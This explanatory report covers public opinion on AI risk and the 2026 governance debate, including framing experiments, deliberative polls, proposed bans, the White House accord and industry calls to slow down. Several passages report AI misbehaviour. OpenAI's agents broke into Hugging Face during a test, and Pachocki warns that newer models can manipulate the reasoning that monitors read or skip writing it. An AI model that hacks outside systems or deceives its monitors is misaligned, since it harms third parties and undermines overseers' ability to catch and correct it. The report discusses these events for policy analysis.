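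Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

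Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Reading about it didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms (by 0.18 points). Every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

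One result fits the critics' claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they had run, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been due to chance.

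The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or jobs. They measured opinions immediately after reading, so they can't show what years of coverage might do. People can also rate two dangers as serious at once, but a government with limited money and staff may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding or regulators' attention.

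Campaigners complain instead that warnings of extinction don't persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people find extinction hard to think about and to connect with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support focusing on closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because a headline can raise someone's estimate of a danger without making them act on it.

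### The Harvard talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an audience that heard the argument for extinction risk from AI at greater length. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions.

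About 180 people came to the event, and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was: 54 people didn't change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

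People who knew the least about the argument changed their minds the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
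| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the argument probably changed less because they had less to learn. The fall among self-described experts came from only two people. More surprisingly, familiarity with the argument made no significant difference to people's estimates before the event. If hearing the argument permanently raised estimates, people who had heard a lot about it should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The effect of a talk may fade, or the newcomers who chose to come may already have been unusually worried.

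The audience was far from typical. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study also had no control group and no follow-up survey to check whether the changes lasted. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* with one co-author, so he helped measure the effect of his own talk.

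Despite these problems, the study is evidence against a simple deficit model, in which people disagree with experts because they know too little. After people heard detailed arguments from a specialist, their estimates moved further from the typical AI researcher's, which was 5% in 2023. The content and source of information matter at least as much as the amount.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

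A deliberative poll is a better test of whether balanced information changes people's views. The organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them briefing material with arguments on each side, and have them discuss it in small groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys but doesn't join the discussions.

In October 2023, Stanford University and Meta held deliberative polls on AI chatbots in four countries, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in control groups. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how many participants said AI had a positive impact.

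| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 points |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 points |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 points |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 points |

Participants became more positive while still recognizing AI's faults. In the United States and Spain, the share who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. Compared with the control group, Americans also became less willing to let chatbots use their past conversations without telling them.

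The participants had agreed to spend a weekend discussing AI, and only about one in ten of the Americans first interviewed took part. Meta, which sells AI products, chose the countries and helped run the event, although an outside committee checked the briefing material. Chang and colleagues compare participants with control groups on specific policy proposals, but not on whether AI has a positive impact, so some of the change in that answer might have happened without the event.

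Later exercises had similar results. Stanford and Meta held another forum in October 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that views of AI's benefits improved considerably in several of these countries. Participants learned some facts about AI but still struggled with technical ones, such as why chatbots make things up. Stanford CDDRL also describes a separate deliberative poll in which people became more supportive of using AI in decisions about refugees, welfare and parole after learning how it would work.

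The Swiss citizens' assembly of November 2025 was smaller but longer. The organisers drew 40 people at random from volunteers, adjusting for age, education and other traits, and the group met for four days. On average, participants said they viewed AI more favourably by the end. But they summed up their position as "AI, good servant, bad master", and called for an independent body to audit AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself.

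The EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly, is part of a university that does AI research, and an EPFL professor gave the main introduction. Participants rated its neutrality highly. Their opinions of AI improved, but their demand for limits didn't fall. There was no control group.

### How much of the gap could information close?

In the deliberative polls of 2023, positive views rose by four to nine points. If the same briefing raised positive answers to Pew's question about AI's effect on the country by as much, it would close between a tenth and a quarter of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. This is a rough guide, since the questions were different and the participants were unusually willing to learn about AI.

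It also applies mainly to ordinary uses of AI. The deliberative polls covered topics such as privacy, chatbots' personalities and public services, but not AI that builds its own successors. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to learning that AI companies use AI to build AI, or to learning what experts think of this. Researchers could do so fairly simply by telling a random half of a representative sample that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, and then asking everyone how worried they were. The Harvard results suggest that worry might rise.

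Even complete information wouldn't make everyone agree, because experts who know a great deal about AI still disagree. In Field's expert survey, one respondent thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it came from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society. Another said the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!"

Changes in how companies use AI might persuade more people than explanations would. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* concludes that information alone doesn't build confidence in AI, because people want to know who controls it and how the rules work. In November 2025, Stanford and several technology companies held a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about letting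 agents handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to it if the agent needed a person's approval before completing an action.

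## How has the difference in views shaped the debate over governing AI?

In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began calling for slower AI development, which most Americans already wanted. Company leaders want to control the pace, while many voters would rather pause or stop development, and President Trump opposes any slowdown. By early December Congress had passed no law limiting how quickly companies may automate AI research, and the main national agreement on AI safety was voluntary.

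### A ban that depends on public support

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried to bring expert warnings and public opinion together by publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and public figures from across the political spectrum signed it. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and there was "strong public buy-in".

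The second condition, public buy-in, made public opinion part of the demand. At the same time, the institute released its survey, in which about 64% of Americans either never wanted superhuman AI or wanted it only once it was confirmed safe and controllable. But the institute didn't explain how anyone would know when the public had bought in. One poll couldn't establish this, because support for a pause or a ban changes so much with the wording of the question.

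### Warnings from inside the companies

The companies' warnings became more specific over the summer. In early June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He worried that politics moves too slowly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

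In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. About 1,337 people at AI companies then signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in full in Clark's *Import AI 467*). The signers included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

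The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, such as ways to check whether everyone was complying. They didn't ask for a slowdown itself, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down could all sign, which may be why so many senior staff at competing companies did.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in his September essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, as Kahn reports. One of the main ways to catch a misbehaving model is to read the reasoning it writes before acting. Pachocki warned that this was becoming less reliable, because the newest models can manipulate that text and do some complex tasks without writing any. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would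 become common until companies and governments agreed on safety standards.

Three days later OpenAI turned this into a policy position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. OpenAI kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher.

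On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that drew the most attention. He wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

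Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law or other rules made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei within hours, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026).

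### A proposed ban and a voluntary accord

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders used the insiders' warnings to argue for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that he quoted both Amodei and the employees' statement. He argued that if the leaders of AI companies admitted they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them continue. The employees had asked only for the means to slow down, so many of them might reject his conclusion.

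Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and companies would need federal approval to release an advanced model. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar said the bill would also ban "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Some staff at AI companies supported the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely result of the current course was an "existential catastrophe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

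The day before, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that he would "only encourage superintelligence" and would not rein it in, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He was also announcing that his government would start calling AI "super intelligence", so he probably meant AI in general. The new name could cause trouble for pollsters. If they ask whether the government should ban superintelligence, some people might now think they mean chatbots.

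On September 29, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of safeguards:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
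- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

None of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could choose an auditor and tests that suited it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". The accord included a version of the outside evaluation his essay had asked for, but not the slower pace.

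### What Congress and the companies have done since

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and several AI bills are now competing for attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A rule about release alone would do little to control models that a company uses only for its own research.

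The president can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans support AI legislation, but a law that Trump opposed would need far more of them than have sponsored the current bills.

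The voluntary system has become somewhat firmer. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic has started letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but wrote that neither was giving them the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

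*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, made the proposals more detailed. Amodei wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A speed limit would need an agreed measure of speed, but METR's estimate for Anthropic had a wide range, so a company near the limit could argue for the lowest plausible figure.

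### Have polls made a difference?

Polls on AI have had little visible effect on federal policy. About two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly when Trump told the United Nations he would encourage it. This may be partly because few voters had ranked AI among their most important issues, and politicians can safely ignore a large majority if hardly anyone in it will change their vote.

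Company leaders gave other reasons for changing their positions. In arguing for regulation, Lehane cited Astra's abilities, OpenAI's data on research acceleration and Pachocki's essay, but no polls. Amodei's two reasons were also about the technology. If these accounts are accurate, insiders moved closer to the public's views because of what they saw inside their companies, though public anger may have made it easier for them to speak out.

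In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues saw a mandate to address AI policy. That mandate is vague, though, because the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose over electricity bills or noise. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Neither the poll nor these measures show that people were voting about self-improving AI.

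After the election, lawmakers gave up some of what the industry had wanted. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. On November 19, one of its sponsors released an outline that would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The other two bills share this change, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The election probably contributed to the change, but it wasn't the only cause, since Amodei also opposed overriding state laws.

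### Should the public decide on a risk it didn't choose?

People usually expect a say before someone else puts their lives at risk. Altman told the UN Security Council that neither a 10% nor a 0.1% chance of catastrophe was remotely acceptable, and that laboratories in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone. A 0.1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to eight million deaths on average. No company could ask everyone for permission, but that doesn't justify leaving the public out of the decision.

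The best reply is that societies impose risks without individual consent all the time. Cars kill pedestrians who never agreed to the danger, and a rule that gave each person a veto would stop almost every new technology. People consent through elected governments instead. On this view, Americans have already had their say by electing Trump, who favours rapid development, and they can elect someone with a different position in 2028.

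This works less well for AI than for cars. Governments can learn from road deaths and change the speed limit, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. Most of the people at risk also live outside the United States and can't vote in its elections. Voters can't judge a risk properly if the companies keep the most useful evidence to themselves.

The public has a strong claim to set limits through law, and to know enough to set them well. That claim doesn't determine where the limits should be. Someone with an incurable disease also has a stake in the decision and might prefer faster progress. Amodei opposes a pause but agrees that society must have a say, and he thinks a slower pace would leave time for that.

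### Does the public know enough?

Many Americans don't know how a chatbot works, and few could explain what a time horizon measures, so it would be foolish to let a poll decide which test a model must pass. Mistakes in technical rules can also leave the main danger unaddressed, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so the bill might not have covered the event that inspired it.

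The Sanders bill has a different problem, which is that its key terms are open to interpretation. Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. On the day Sanders first announced his plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI. To apply the bill's definition to a system like that, a court would have to decide which domains count and how to compare people with machines in each one. The ban on AI developing new AI "instead of humans" is also open to interpretation, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code but people still direct the research.

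These are reasons for lawmakers and the specialists who advise them to draft carefully, but they don't count against letting the public choose the goal. Voters don't need to understand reactor physics to decide how much risk from nuclear power they will accept, and expertise in neural networks doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear. Experts also disagree about the dangers, so if the decision were left to them, people would still have to argue about which experts to ask.

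Lack of knowledge is a good reason to discount public opinion on a technical matter, such as whether a 50% success rate is a sensible threshold, but a poor reason to discount the value judgement that no benefit is worth a small chance of extinction. Someone who makes that judgement may understand the facts well. Polls rarely show which kind of opinion a person holds, because some people who choose a pause have weighed the risks and others are vaguely afraid of robots.

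### Are the warnings hype or self-interest?

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. An agreement to limit every company's pace could lock in the leader's advantage. Amodei almost says this when he writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law usually stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements tend to harm customers.

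Others think the warnings are advertising. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that one common reading of Amodei's essay is that it was a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. Investors might be attracted to a product powerful enough to threaten humanity. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. But the prospectus warning is weak evidence of hype, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and can be sued if they don't.

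The Hugging Face break-in and METR's assessment of Anthropic are evidence against the charge of pure hype. It is also hard to dismiss employees as salespeople when they endorse a ban on their employers' main goal. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

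A more serious charge is that AI companies favor rules that serve their own interests. A company trying to protect itself would probably want a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, in passages that thezvi quotes. OpenAI's record is more mixed, since its policy blueprint would let federal law override state laws on the same risks. To address the worry about small competitors, Lehane proposes applying the strictest rules only to the handful of companies with the most capable models. That would spare start-ups the cost of compliance, but a limit on the pace of development could still make it harder for a company in fourth place to catch up.

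Even a sincere executive has reasons to find his own company trustworthy. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Karpf's main point is that if the dangers are as great as Amodei believes, the industry shouldn't set its own limits, and this holds whatever Amodei's motives are. Amodei now agrees, at least in part, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Suspicion of company motives is therefore a better argument for independent regulation than for ignoring the warnings.

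### Benefits and China

A slowdown would have victims too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose a year's delay in AI also delays cures that would save five million people a year. If the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million lives on average, so it would be worth it. If the cures would save 20 million people a year, the same delay wouldn't be worth it unless we also count future generations. The calculation is crude, and nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. It might not reduce it at all if companies wasted the time.

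Slower frontier development wouldn't stop doctors and scientists from using the models that already exist, and Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast". Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since it makes more powerful AI the answer to powerful AI. The argument is less circular if defenders can control a new model and use it before attackers have anything as good.

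The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would take the lead. Trump said at the signing of the accord that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. How long American companies can safely delay progress depends on the size of their lead. Suppose they are nine months ahead, and both countries normally progress at the same speed. If the Americans cut their speed in half, China catches up after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months of progress, so they are nine months behind where they would have been. Whether the slowdown is gentler or sharper, the delay can't exceed the original lead unless the Americans are willing to fall behind.

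To gain the "extra year or two" he hopes for, Amodei would need a lead over China that long, slower progress in China, or China's agreement. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and measures to stop its companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Chinese companies rely heavily on such copying, they would also slow down when American companies did. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is.

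Attempts to hold China back could make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from governing AI. Sanders compares such an agreement to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, but improvements to an algorithm are much harder for inspectors to count than missiles. Large data centres are easier to find, so a treaty that limited computing power might be easier to enforce than one that limited research.

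Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices" and not a law of nature. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which shows that some cooperation is possible. The hotline could help each government find out whether the other is having the same problems, though it doesn't slow anyone down. The risk of losing to China is a strong argument against a long American pause that China ignores, but a much weaker one against outside evaluators, incident reports or a slowdown shorter than the American lead.
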